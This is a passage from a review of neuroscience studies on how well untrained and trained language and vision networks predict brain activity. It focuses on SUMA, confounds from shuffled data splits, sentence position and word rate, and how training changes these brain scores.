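AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that more attention heads can capture more relations between words, but in a random network those relations are arbitrary. A simpler explanation is that each head computes a differently weighted average of the context, so more heads give the regression more averages to choose from. With starting weights on GPT-2's scale, the heads also weight tokens more unevenly at this width than in GPT2-XL. A token whose attention score is one standard deviation above average gets about five times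 the weight of an average token, compared with 1.9 times in GPT2-XL.

In an earlier, shorter version of the work, *A Simple Untrained Recurrent Attention Architecture Aligns to the Human Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Bosselut and Schrimpf (2024) also found that a simple mean was comparable to attention, which supports the emphasis on averaging. They reported no significant difference between trained and untrained models overall (p = 0.33), but they compared only a handful of models and could easily have missed a real difference.

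### Where the untrained model wins and loses

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the three familiar datasets to design SUMA and held back two others until the design was final. In Wehbe2014, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in the scanner. In Tuckute2024, five people read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences. The table shows raw correlations and their ceilings, which the team estimated mostly from how well other participants' responses predict each person's own.

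| | Pereira2018 | Fedorenko2016 | Blank2014 | Wehbe2014 | Tuckute2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMA, untrained | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, untrained | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, trained | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| GPT2-XL, untrained | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| GPT2-XL, trained | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

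SUMA beats both trained models on four of the five datasets, including one that wasn't used to design it. But its score on Blank2014 is 2.7 times the ceiling, and a model of what the brain does with language shouldn't be able to exceed the ceiling by that much. AlKhamissi and colleagues think the ceilings are too low, because they come from predicting one person's noisy data from other people's noisy data.

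Temporal autocorrelation could also produce such a score. Slow drifts in one person's signal don't appear in other people's, so the ceiling excludes them, but a regression can still fit them under a shuffled split.

In Tuckute2024, each participant read the sentences in a different random order, and the researchers averaged the responses over participants, which removes most of the autocorrelation. SUMA scores 0.19 in this column, well below the trained models and slightly below untrained GPT2-XL. Defenders of the view could reply that the sentences are only six words long, so attention has very little to combine. Still, this is the only dataset on which SUMA scores below the trained models, and slow drifts can hardly help it here.

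As controls, AlKhamissi and colleagues fed the models either shuffled tokens or the same number of random tokens, and regression scores fell on some of the datasets. On Fedorenko2016, random tokens did about as well as the real sentences. They point out that most words in those sentences occur only once, and that unique words are interchangeable for an untrained network. They also report that sentence length and position explained only a small part of SUMA's predictions on Pereira2018, unlike in a reanalysis of untrained GPT2-XL on the same data.

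In the controls, RDM scores behaved unexpectedly with random input on some datasets, even for trained models. Centered kernel alignment, which also has no fitted readout, sometimes gave its highest score to completely random tokens. Agreement between regression and RDM scores, one of the earlier checks by Schrimpf and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that an untrained model represents language.

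### Response profiles

A brain-like model should also respond to different kinds of input the way the language network does. Neuroscientists have compared the network's responses to normal sentences, lists of unconnected words, "Jabberwocky" sentences, whose content words are nonwords, and lists of nonwords. The language network responds most strongly to normal sentences and least to nonword lists, with the other two in between. Its activity patterns also distinguish real words from nonwords more reliably than they distinguish sentences from lists.

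SUMA's selected units showed the same profile. The resemblance disappeared with a word-based tokenizer or with randomly chosen units. Part of the match follows from the selection, because AlKhamissi and colleagues picked units that responded more to sentences than to nonwords, though they tested them on different examples. Jabberwocky mixes nonwords with real function words such as "the", so simply counting familiar and unfamiliar word pieces would also place it between sentences and nonwords. The profile shows that an untrained network can separate these conditions, but it isn't strong evidence that the network does so in the way the brain does.

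### An untrained encoder with a trained decoder

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that the human language network is a simple, generic encoder that turns words into useful features without having learned much, and that a later system learns to use those features, for example to produce speech.

To test whether random features are useful in this way, they froze SUMA and trained one or two ordinary transformer layers on top of it to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. For comparison, they trained the same layers directly on random word vectors. Perplexity, the usual measure of success, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also correlated how improbable each word was under the model with how long people took to read it.

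| Input to the trained layers | Perplexity, one layer | Reading times, one layer | Perplexity, two layers | Reading times, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors | 60.3 | 0.446 | 20.2 | 0.442 |
| SUMA's final output | 30.5 | 0.452 | 20.8 | 0.449 |
| SUMA's selected units | 22.2 | 0.451 | 16.5 | 0.453 |

SUMA helps a lot when there is only one trained layer, because a single layer of attention can combine the context only once and SUMA gives it some context that is already combined. A second trained layer can combine the context itself, and SUMA's final output then gives no advantage. The selected units still help, so random features are somewhat useful as a starting point for learning.

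The reading-time result supports the view less. AlKhamissi and colleagues report a new record, above the 0.32 to 0.37 that trained GPT-2 models reach. But layers trained on random word vectors alone, without SUMA, reach about 0.44, so nearly all of the improvement over GPT-2 comes from something other than the untrained encoder.

The researchers who built SUMA don't regard it as a perfect model of the language system, and they ask for better recordings. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much the same group, reports that brain scores rise during training as models learn the rules of language.

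### Untrained networks and visual cortex

Vision researchers had a similar debate. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. The standard explanation was that training teaches the networks the features the brain uses.

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, tested this by comparing networks' RDMs for 92 images with RDMs from the brain responses of 15 adults. They used AlexNet, an image classifier, and a variant with different normalisation and an edge-detecting filter as its first stage. The variant with random weights matched IT at least as well as the trained standard AlexNet did. Training improved the standard AlexNet's match but worsened the variant's. None of the networks reached the noise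 ceiling.

Even this untrained network contains weights that somebody chose, because its edge detector is hand-made. Truzzi and Cusack argue that the edge detector alone can't explain the result, since edge detectors had done much worse than AlexNet in earlier tests. In a follow-up study, *Understanding CNNs as a Model of the Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2020), they conclude that researchers need to know both how similar a model is to the brain and why.

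Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) defend this view for convolutional networks in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network matched human V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than the same network did after standard training, but the untrained network's correlation was only 0.053. In the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the study found no detectable difference between the networks, although their accuracy at classifying images ranged from 10% to 75%.

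*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for convolutional architectures that match the brain with random weights. The best ones matched it better than trained image classifiers did. This shows how much architecture can contribute, but the search selected architectures for brain alignment, so the brain data shaped them even though their weights stayed random.

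The parallel between vision and language has limits. A convolutional filter responds to a small patch of an image, as cells in early visual cortex do. Nearby pixels tend to be related, and even a random filter can exploit that. A random attention head has no similar structure to exploit in language, because the token numbers it starts from don't indicate which words are related.

### The same wiring with different starting weights

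If architecture alone explains the untrained scores, the rule for drawing the random weights shouldn't matter much. Hosseini and colleagues compared two untrained 12-layer GPT-2 networks on Pereira2018, and the comparison tests this directly because the networks had identical units and connections. The network with the Hugging Face library's standard starting weights scored well above chance (p < 0.0001), while the one whose weights all came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02 scored about zero (p = 0.14).

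The two rules sound alike, because GPT-2's standard rule also uses a standard deviation of 0.02 for most of its matrices. The main difference is in layer normalisation, which rescales each vector $x$ before attention and before the MLP:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trainable weights. The standard rule sets every entry of $\gamma$ to 1 and every entry of $\beta$ to 0, so the network starts with plain normalisation. When $\gamma$ comes from the normal distribution, its entries have random signs and a typical size of 0.02, so the part of the signal that depends on the text is about fifty times smaller when it enters attention and the MLP.

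Hosseini and colleagues examined activity across the layers of the untrained network and found that it propagates through them, as expected with residual connections. Activity dying out therefore doesn't explain the result.

The same residual connections may help explain the zero score. If attention contributes very little and the token's own vector passes through intact, the activations for the last word contain little information about the rest of the sentence. Hosseini and colleagues used the last word to represent each sentence, and in the LLaMA experiments a last token without context predicted almost nothing. This explanation is only a conjecture. Hosseini and colleagues also report that changing the standard deviation of the initial weights had minimal effect, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation that depends on the size of attention's contribution.

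They think the above-baseline scores may arise because some ways of setting the starting weights make the representations of different sentences more similar to one another. That would fit the shared direction and the running averages that standard starting weights produce in an untrained transformer.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that untrained models' scores are not evidence that architecture alone is brain-like, but they still defend a weaker form of the analogy with evolution. Developers choose starting weights that make a network learn efficiently, so useful biases may be "baked into" a model before training. Evolution may likewise have set up connections in the brain that filter information in particular ways before a child has learned anything.

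This defence is reasonable up to a point, because evolution shaped the strength of connections as well as the wiring diagram. A newborn's brain corresponds to an architecture together with its starting weights, so the analogy doesn't require the architecture to succeed alone. But the standard initialization rule contains very little information. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 helps signals and gradients pass through a deep network, and it would do the same in a network for images or protein sequences. If a good brain score depends on that setting, the score could reflect how well the network mixes and preserves its input rather than innate knowledge of language.

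Hosseini and colleagues also argue that if a few bits of information in the starting weights are enough to reach a certain brain score, a trained model's score is not meaningful unless it is higher. They applied the same reasoning to their second benchmark, which used activations to predict reading times. Both untrained versions predicted reading times reliably better than chance, including the one that had failed to predict brain responses. The team therefore judged that the predictions probably had little to do with how the models represent language, and moved those results to the supplement.

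## The view that untrained scores reflect simple stimulus properties

If an untrained network predicts brain responses because it preserves its input, researchers should be able to work out which parts of the input the regression uses. Some have compared untrained architectures to see what the best ones have in common. Others have built baselines from a few numbers, such as a sentence's place in its passage, and checked whether an untrained network predicts anything these baselines don't.

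### Repeated words in an audiobook

In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) used fMRI recordings of 51 people who listened to all 15,435 words of *The Little Prince* in nine runs of about ten minutes. They trained all their models themselves, with the same vocabulary size, which removes some of the differences that complicate the comparison of 43 models by Schrimpf and colleagues. The models were GloVe, GPT-2, the bidirectional transformer BERT, and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that carries a summary of earlier words from one word to the next. The last three had one, two or four layers. Untrained GloVe assigns each word a random vector of 768 numbers, which is the same wherever the word occurs.

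For each listener, they fitted the regression on seven runs, chose the penalty on an eighth and predicted the ninth. The test data therefore always came from a separate part of the book, as in a contiguous split.

Every untrained model did better than chance. Random word vectors and the untrained LSTM scored highest, with an average correlation of about 0.063 in the voxels that responded most consistently across listeners. With four layers each, untrained BERT scored 0.007 below the LSTM and untrained GPT-2 scored 0.016 below it. Adding layers made untrained GPT-2 worse and hardly affected BERT or the LSTM. This ranking counts against the view that the transformer architecture is brain-like, because random word vectors have almost no architecture.

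Pasquiou and colleagues attribute the ranking to repeated words. Random word vectors represent a word the same way each time it appears, so the response that the regression learns for "the" in the training runs carries over to the test run. In an untrained transformer, the vector for "the" varies slightly with context, so the learned response carries over less well. They suggest that the untrained LSTM is less sensitive to context and so behaves more like the random vectors.

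The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and they had no baseline to distinguish it from an effect of word rate, which could produce a similar result. To match the slow blood response, they spread each word's activations over several seconds and added up the overlapping contributions, so the features are larger where the narrator speaks faster. A regression on random word vectors can then estimate the number of words by giving all the common words a similar weight. That estimate would be enough for a positive score in a voxel that simply responds more when there is more speech.

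The strong results for random word vectors differ from those of Schrimpf and colleagues, whose random embedding averaged below 15% of the noise ceiling while untrained transformers did much better. This is likely because the studies split their data differently. Mixing in context makes an untrained transformer's representations of neighbouring sentences similar, which raises its scores when a shuffled split puts neighbours in both the training and test data. When the test data come from a separate run, this mixing mainly makes repeated words harder to recognise.

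Training raised the average correlation of all four models, by 0.015 for GloVe, 0.031 for the LSTM, 0.044 for BERT and 0.045 for GPT-2. The transformers started lower but gained the most, and once trained they did better with more layers.

Training produced its largest gains mostly outside the voxels that untrained networks predicted best. For the LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT, Pasquiou and colleagues compared the tenth of voxels that gained most from training with the tenth that each untrained network predicted best. The three networks shared 75% of the first group and 79% of the second, but the two sets of shared voxels overlapped by only 18%. This suggests that training does more than sharpen what a random network already captures, since in that case the largest gains should come where the untrained scores were highest. The largest gains came at the border of the core language regions and in areas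 such as the angular gyrus, where the trained LSTM also beat trained GloVe. Since the LSTM uses context and GloVe doesn't, Pasquiou and colleagues take this as evidence that these areas combine words.

### A model that knows only which sentences are neighbours

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles has reanalysed Pereira2018, Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014, the datasets behind the untrained scores that started the debate. Feghhi and colleagues published the first version of the reanalysis in 2024. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) extended it to 45 models.

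They first examined the shuffled split. To measure how much a model's score under this split can increase from giving neighbouring sentences similar features, they built a model that does only that. This model, which they call the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model, contains no information about the text except where each passage begins and ends.

The construction starts with one feature for every sentence, which makes 384 in the larger Pereira2018 experiment. Each sentence has a 1 for its own feature and a 0 for all the others. A bell-shaped filter then blurs these values within each passage but never across a boundary. Leaving aside scaling and the treatment of passage edges, feature $j$ of sentence $i$ becomes

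$$x_{ij} = \begin{cases} \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same passage} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ controls the amount of blurring. Feghhi and colleagues got the best results on Pereira2018 with $\sigma = 2.2$. A sentence then has a value of 1 for its own feature, 0.90 for that of the sentence next to it, 0.66 for one two places away and 0.39 for one three places away.

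Suppose the second sentence of the clarinet passage is in the test set and the other three are in the training set. Its features closely resemble those of the other three and have nothing in common with those of any other passage. The regression therefore predicts something like a weighted average of the responses to those three sentences, which is accurate whenever responses stay similar throughout a passage.

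With a contiguous split, all four clarinet sentences are in the test set. Their features are zero throughout the training data, so the regression learns nothing about them and predicts the average training response for all four sentences, which guarantees that the model's score is zero.

With shuffled splits, Hadidi and colleagues found that the autocorrelation model roughly matched or beat trained GPT2-XL on all three datasets when they used ordinary least squares, as Schrimpf and colleagues had. Ridge regression narrowed the gap on Pereira2018, but GPT2-XL still did not score significantly higher on any dataset. When both models were fitted together, the autocorrelation model accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in Pereira2018, over 50% in Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% in Blank2014.

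The result is most extreme for Blank2014, where the autocorrelation model's $R^2$ in the 2024 analysis was about 104 times that of GPT2-XL. Feghhi and colleagues point out that Blank2014 has a brain image every two seconds, while Pereira2018 has a response about every eight seconds. The preprocessing probably also contributed. It removed all fluctuations faster than 0.09 cycles per second, so the remaining signal takes at least 11 seconds to complete a cycle. Each image can then be estimated quite accurately from the ones just before and after it.

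Some of what the autocorrelation model predicts is probably a response to the text rather than scanner drift. Sentences in a passage share a topic, so a voxel that responds to music will respond similarly throughout the clarinet passage. Participants in Pereira2018 also read every passage three times, in runs whose order varied, and averaging the three responses should remove some of the drift. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets can't separate the two sources. They object that a model can get a high score under shuffled splits without representing anything about language.

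Shuffled splits also affect comparisons between layers of a trained network. On Pereira2018, the early and late layers of trained GPT2-XL scored best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored best with contiguous splits, which are a stricter test. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on the pooling method, so the best layer with shuffled splits would tend to be one of the worst with contiguous ones. On Fedorenko2016, which has less autocorrelation, the two sets of scores broadly agreed.

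Hadidi and colleagues also re-examined the main finding by Schrimpf and colleagues about trained models, that those with better next-word prediction have higher brain scores. With contiguous splits and the best pooling method for each model, they found this correlation only when they included static word embeddings, which do badly on both measures. Among models that use context, it was no longer significant on any of the three datasets. They also corrected a mistake in the original analysis of Pereira2018, which had included sentences from other passages on the same topic in the models' context.

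### Position and word rate under contiguous splits

Untrained GPT2-XL still predicts some brain responses when whole passages are held out, so it must use something that different passages have in common. Hadidi and colleagues suspected position and word rate, both of which an untrained GPT-2 encodes through its position vectors and the asymmetry of GELU. They built a separate baseline for each dataset:

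| | Position features | Word rate feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Four numbers that mark the sentence's place in its passage, blurred so that adjacent places are similar | Number of words in the sentence |
| Fedorenko2016 | One number that rises steadily over the eight words, and eight blurred numbers that mark each word's place | None, because each response covers one word |
| Blank2014 | Several numbers that rise from the start of the story and level off at different times, within 102 seconds at most | Number of words in the two-second stretch |

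The second sentence of the clarinet passage has the same position features as the second sentence of every other passage, so what the regression learns from the accordion passage also applies to the clarinet passage. This isn't possible with the autocorrelation model.

The baseline for Pereira2018 has five features, while GPT2-XL has 1,600. When a regression included both, the researchers used banded ridge regression, which allows a different penalty for each group of features. With a single penalty, a value large enough to prevent overfitting on the 1,600 features could also suppress the five useful ones. The researchers tried 48 settings of the position features to match the number of GPT2-XL layers they could choose from.

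These baselines predicted brain responses about as well as untrained GPT2-XL on all three datasets, and they accounted for over 98% of the variance the network explained in each. Adding the untrained network to the baseline did not significantly improve predictions for any of the 13,553 voxels, 97 electrodes or 60 regions.

In the 2024 analysis of Pereira2018, Feghhi and colleagues fitted regressions with all seven combinations of sentence position, sentence length and untrained GPT2-XL. In both experiments, the regression with position and length but not the network had the highest $R^2$. Position mattered more in the 384-sentence experiment, and length in the 243-sentence one. Before correcting for the number of tests, adding the network significantly improved predictions in fewer than 2% of voxels, which is below the 5% expected by chance at a 5% threshold if the network made no difference.

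The study used ten random draws of the starting weights and picked the best layer for each. In the 384-sentence experiment, the best layer for six of the ten draws was the input, before any attention or MLP. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score reflects brain-like computation.

Sentence position and length could also explain the untrained scores in *From Language to Cognition*. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics in Pereira2018 and found that untrained models still reached about 50% of the trained models' score, which they attribute to the way the networks integrate context. But holding out topics doesn't remove position or length, because the held-out passages also have first sentences and long sentences. In the 2024 analysis, these two properties alone reached 43% of trained GPT2-XL's $R^2$ in one experiment and 85% in the other. The two studies used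 different measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an untrained score of about half the trained one isn't by itself evidence of anything beyond position and length. When AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the parts of an untrained transformer separately, attention combined with positional encoding did best, which fits either explanation.

### How much of a trained network's score these properties cover

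The same method can show how much of a trained network's score comes from simple properties. Let $M$ be a set of simple features and let LLM be the language model's activations. Feghhi and colleagues define the share of the language model's explained variance that $M$ also explains as

$$\Omega_{\text{LLM}}(M) = \left(1 - \frac{R^{2*}_{M+\text{LLM}} - R^{2*}_{M}}{R^2_{\text{LLM}}}\right) \times 100\% .$$

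The numerator is what the language model adds to the simple features. Dividing it by what the language model explains by itself gives the share of that amount that only the language model can explain. The simple features cover the rest. The asterisks mark a correction for overfitting. Adding features can make predictions on new data worse, so for each voxel the researchers used the best-scoring combination of the relevant features. The combination in the first term had to include the language model.

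In the 384-sentence experiment, sentence position and length had a corrected $R^2$ of 0.0147. Adding trained GPT2-XL raised it to 0.0340, and GPT2-XL alone had 0.0315. The share is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.0340 - 0.0147}{0.0315} = 1 - 0.61 = 0.39 ,$$

or 39%. Feghhi and colleagues calculated the share for each participant before averaging and got almost the same figure, 39.1%, with a standard error of 7.8 points.

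They then added more complex features one group at a time:

| Features | Share of trained GPT2-XL, 384 sentences | Share of trained GPT2-XL, 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Position and length | 39% | 61% |
| Plus static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Plus word senses | 86% | 93% |
| Plus syntax | 90% | 98% |

The word-sense features have different vectors for "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the computer device. For the syntax features, the researchers replaced the content words of each sentence with random words of the same grammatical type, ran 100 of these variants through GPT2-XL and averaged the activations. The averaging removes most of the meaning and leaves the sentence structure. The syntax features come from the trained network itself, so they are not simple, but they add only a few percentage points.

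Static word embeddings, which are a product of training, account for the largest step in the 384-sentence experiment. The embeddings in the table are averages of activations from RoBERTa, a trained transformer, but plain GloVe vectors accounted for about as much. A random network has no learned word vectors, so position and length can explain its score almost completely while leaving 61% of the trained network's score unexplained in this experiment. Most of that remainder comes from learned information about individual words.

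The published reanalysis used a version of the formula that corrects for overfitting per participant instead of per voxel, and it found a similar pattern on the other datasets. In Pereira2018, position, word rate and GloVe accounted for over 85% of the variance that trained GPT2-XL explained. GloVe added nothing to position and word rate in Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014, so Hadidi and colleagues left it out. Position alone accounted for over 80% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in Fedorenko2016, and position with word rate accounted for nearly 100% in Blank2014. Adding GPT2-XL to these baselines significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of voxels in Pereira2018, 4.7% of electrodes in Fedorenko2016 and none of the regions in Blank2014. Three other trained models gave similar results.

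On Pereira2018, trained GPT2-XL still beat the combined baseline significantly across participants with two of the three pooling methods. Its advantage seems real, but too small and spread across too many voxels to detect in most of them individually. The voxel-level test also has low statistical power, because it has to detect a small improvement in predicting noisy responses to a few hundred sentences.

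The Blank2014 figure deserves less weight than the others because the formula divides by the variance that the language model explains, which is close to zero on this dataset. Feghhi and colleagues found that trained GPT2-XL predicted Blank2014 no better than chance under contiguous splits. With so little explained variance, noise can change the result a lot. For example, if a model explains 0.1% of the variance and adds 0.05% beyond the baseline, the baseline's share is 50%, but it rises to 100% if noise reduces that addition to zero.

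Position information seems to affect the brain scores of trained networks more generally. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared scores for activations with and without explicit position information, and found that the scores of unidirectional models depended on it more than those of bidirectional models.

A high share also doesn't show which features the brain responds to. In Pereira2018, position and word rate accounted for around 55% of the variance explained by GloVe and over 80% of that explained by the syntax features. Word meaning and syntax vary with position in these passages, so any of them can explain the same variance in the regression. This overlap also makes it less certain that the brain responses reflect position itself. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that Pereira2018 is poorly suited to identifying which linguistic features make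 language models predictive.

### What position may stand in for

Fedorenko2016 shows why word position might be more than a nuisance variable. In many of its electrodes, the response rises over a sentence's eight words, so a baseline that uses only word position does well. In the original experiment, Fedorenko and colleagues also showed participants Jabberwocky sentences and lists of eight unconnected words or eight nonwords. If the response reflected only position or preparation for the end of the trial, it should have risen in the same way for all of these.

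Nonword lists produced no steady rise in activity. For word lists and Jabberwocky, activity rose over the first three words and then fell, perhaps because participants gave up trying to make sense of the string. It kept rising to the last word only for sentences. Attention and memory load are unlikely explanations, since participants had to remember the items in every condition and the nonword lists were the hardest. The main analysis had only four participants, and the difference between sentences and word lists narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Even so, the rise seems to depend on the string making sense.

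Encoding studies use a version of the data that contains only the sentences, all eight words long. By the fifth word, about the same amount of meaning has accumulated in every sentence, so a regression can't separate the effects of position and meaning. Responses to the word lists could help, because a model with only position features would have to predict the same rise for them as for sentences.

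Hadidi and colleagues make the same point about their own baseline, saying it is unclear whether the position signals in Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016 reflect linguistic content that varies with position, a representation of position itself, or both. For instance, the passages in the 384-sentence experiment tend to organise their information similarly, and many of the Fedorenko2016 sentences have similar syntax. In Blank2014, by contrast, the position signal comes at the beginnings of stories. In 2023, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth had found a similar signal in the first 100 seconds of other recorded stories and removed that stretch from their test data.

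This defence helps trained models more than untrained ones. If the rising activity reflects the construction of meaning, then predicting it could be a sign that a trained network also constructs meaning. An untrained network has no access to the meaning of "The red balloon rose up into the clouds". It can predict the rise only because it distinguishes word positions, which the baseline does with nine numbers.

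### How far the reanalysis reaches

*Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (Nastase, 2025) responds to a preprint of the later paper. Nastase, who studies the brain's response to long spoken stories, agreed that shuffled splits had undermined central results. He worried mainly that readers would take the paper as a verdict on encoding models in general. He compared the paper with earlier corrections in fMRI research, such as the one about "voodoo correlations", which people had read too broadly.

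He noted that many groups had avoided the problem by using contiguous splits or separate test stories, as in papers by Caucheteux and King, by Toneva, and by the research groups of Huth and Hasson, with whom Nastase has worked. Many fMRI studies had also controlled for word rate since at least 2016. The correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores, which disappeared in the reanalysis, had appeared in much larger datasets, including one with fMRI recordings from 100 people.

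Nastase also found the three datasets odd. They have few participants, and two of them use short, simplified texts that may leave little room for a language model's advantage to show. Long, varied stories might contain much more that a trained model can predict and a position counter can't.

Nastase also objected that all these analyses use voxels that respond more strongly to sentences than to nonwords. A voxel can meet this criterion by responding strongly to every sentence, whatever it says. Its response would then vary little between sentences, and an encoding model can only predict that variation. The selection might therefore favour voxels in which position and length are the main things left to predict. He did not claim to know that this happens. However, other groups have found that language models also predict responses well outside these regions, so the result for the selected voxels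 may not hold elsewhere.

Nastase also wrote that if nobody had removed slow drifts from the recordings, they would have contributed to the autocorrelation model's success. The published paper reports that the preprocessing did remove them, with a filter that cut fluctuations with periods longer than 200 seconds in Pereira2018. But a four-sentence passage takes about 36 seconds, so a fluctuation that lasts for one passage would get through the filter. He also objected that the preprint standardised the features over the whole dataset, which lets information about the test data leak into training. The published version standardises them with the training data only.

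Hadidi and colleagues limit their published conclusions in line with several of these points. They changed the title from one in which "Illusions of alignment" "emerge from fragile methods" to one in which spurious alignment "can emerge". They restrict the claims to the three datasets and write that the results do not imply "a field-general failure". They accept that the choice of voxels may favour position and word rate. They also accept that small, noisy datasets may put large models at a disadvantage, because a regression with 1,600 features overfits more easily than one with five. They describe the evidence on next-word prediction from other datasets as mixed but leaning towards a positive correlation.

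The audiobook study by Pasquiou and colleagues is some evidence that simple properties matter outside these datasets, since random word vectors did as well there as any untrained network. But it didn't measure position or word rate, and the reanalysis didn't include long stories. The figure of over 98% applies only to untrained GPT2-XL on three small datasets.

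## The view that training supplies what matters

Position and sentence length explain nearly all of untrained GPT2-XL's score on Pereira2018, but much less of the trained network's. Researchers who hold this view care about the part of the trained network's score that these two features don't explain. They treat the untrained score as a baseline, and think we can learn about the brain from a network only through what the network has learned from text.

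A network trained on text can gain lexical knowledge, or knowledge of individual words, which static word embeddings also contain. It may also learn how words combine into phrases and sentences, which is the subject of most claims about brain-like processing. A higher score after training than before shows that learning helped the network, but either kind of learning could produce the improvement.

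### How much text a network needs

Hosseini and colleagues trained four versions of a 12-layer GPT-2, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from books and Wikipedia, and scored each on Pereira2018. Critics often object that language models are trained on far more words than any person hears. By one estimate, a child hears about 100 million words in ten years.

Scores rose with the amount of training text. The untrained network with standard starting weights and the versions trained on 1 million and 10 million words all scored significantly below a fully trained GPT-2. The versions trained on 100 million and 1 billion words did not differ significantly from the fully trained model (p = 0.99 and p = 0.82). These p-values are corrected for five comparisons, so 0.99 corresponds to only about 0.2 before correction. With so few participants, the test could easily miss a modest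 difference. The 100-million-word version scored close to the fully trained model, but the data don't show that the two were equal.

In a second experiment, the team followed one GPT-2 through its training on 9 billion tokens of web text. Its score levelled off after about 1 billion tokens and was still significantly lower after 105 million. This can be reconciled with the first experiment because the network with 100 million words had read them many times, processing 1.9 billion tokens before its next-word prediction stopped improving. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that a child, unlike this network, doesn't hear the same ten years of speech repeatedly.

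They followed the procedure of Schrimpf and colleagues, who used shuffled splits. Two of their test sets also had 78 sentences, which can't be made up of whole four-sentence passages, so the splits were not contiguous. Training should make such a split easier to exploit, because a trained network can detect that two sentences are both about clarinets. Some of the rise may therefore come from better matching of neighbouring sentences.

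Hosseini and colleagues compared their trained models with an untrained control but not with static embeddings, so the gain could be only lexical. The last three layers kept improving with more text, while layers 4 to 9 did best after only 1 million words. They connect this with evidence that later layers represent more context, which would suggest that the gain was more than lexical. But Hadidi and colleagues found that a shuffled split can nearly reverse the ranking of layers on this dataset, so the pattern may not be reliable.

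### Electrodes and films

Subramaniam and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks*, used contiguous splits and recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Seven epilepsy patients aged 4 to 19 watched feature films while the electrodes recorded activity at 1,090 sites. The researchers divided each film into events, which were either spoken words or scene cuts, and paired each event with a sentence of dialogue and a film frame. They then predicted the activity in the window from two seconds before each event to two seconds after it.

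The researchers tested 14 networks, some for text, some for images and some for both, each with trained and with random weights. At 498 electrodes, at least one network predicted the activity reliably enough to analyse. At 120 of these, only a trained network met the criteria for comparison. The researchers compared trained and untrained networks at another 278 with a bootstrap test, which repeats a comparison on many random resamples of the data. The trained networks predicted activity better at all 278, by an average of 0.107 in $r$. The paper doesn't account for the remaining 100 electrodes.

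Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that experience is necessary to predict activity in these recordings. "Necessary" is too strong. The bootstrap test required both the trained and the random network to predict activity above chance in at least ten time windows, so random networks also had some success at these electrodes. Still, the advantage for trained networks is more consistent here than in any of the other studies, and the contiguous splits make it hard to attribute to slow drifts.

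Because the main comparison did not include static word embeddings, the text networks' gain could be purely lexical. The image networks' gain could come from learning to recognise faces and objects.

### Scores over the course of training

Following a single network through training avoids comparing models that differ in several ways at once. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this in *From Language to Cognition*, with untrained models as a control, and found that brain scores rose. But a network's word vectors improve over the same period as its grammar, so the rise could still come from the better word vectors.

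Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, broke the rise down by brain region. They used the 1,000 unrelated sentences of Tuckute2024 and Pythia, a family of models whose developers released many versions saved during training. Scores rose in every region of the left-hemisphere language network. The earliest version had received a single training update, so it is almost an untrained control, though they did not test a network with no training.

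They also looked for a change inside the network that might explain the rise. Let $z_k$ be a layer's vector for token $k$ and let $v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$ be the step from one token to the next. The curvature of a sentence with $L$ tokens is the average angle between successive steps:

$$C = \frac{1}{L-2} \sum_{k=1}^{L-2} \arccos\left( \frac{v_{k+1} \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1} \rVert \, \lVert v_k \rVert} \right) .$$

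If the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, as they nearly are at the input of an untrained network, the cosine between successive steps is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. Lower curvature means the vectors follow a smoother path through the sentence.

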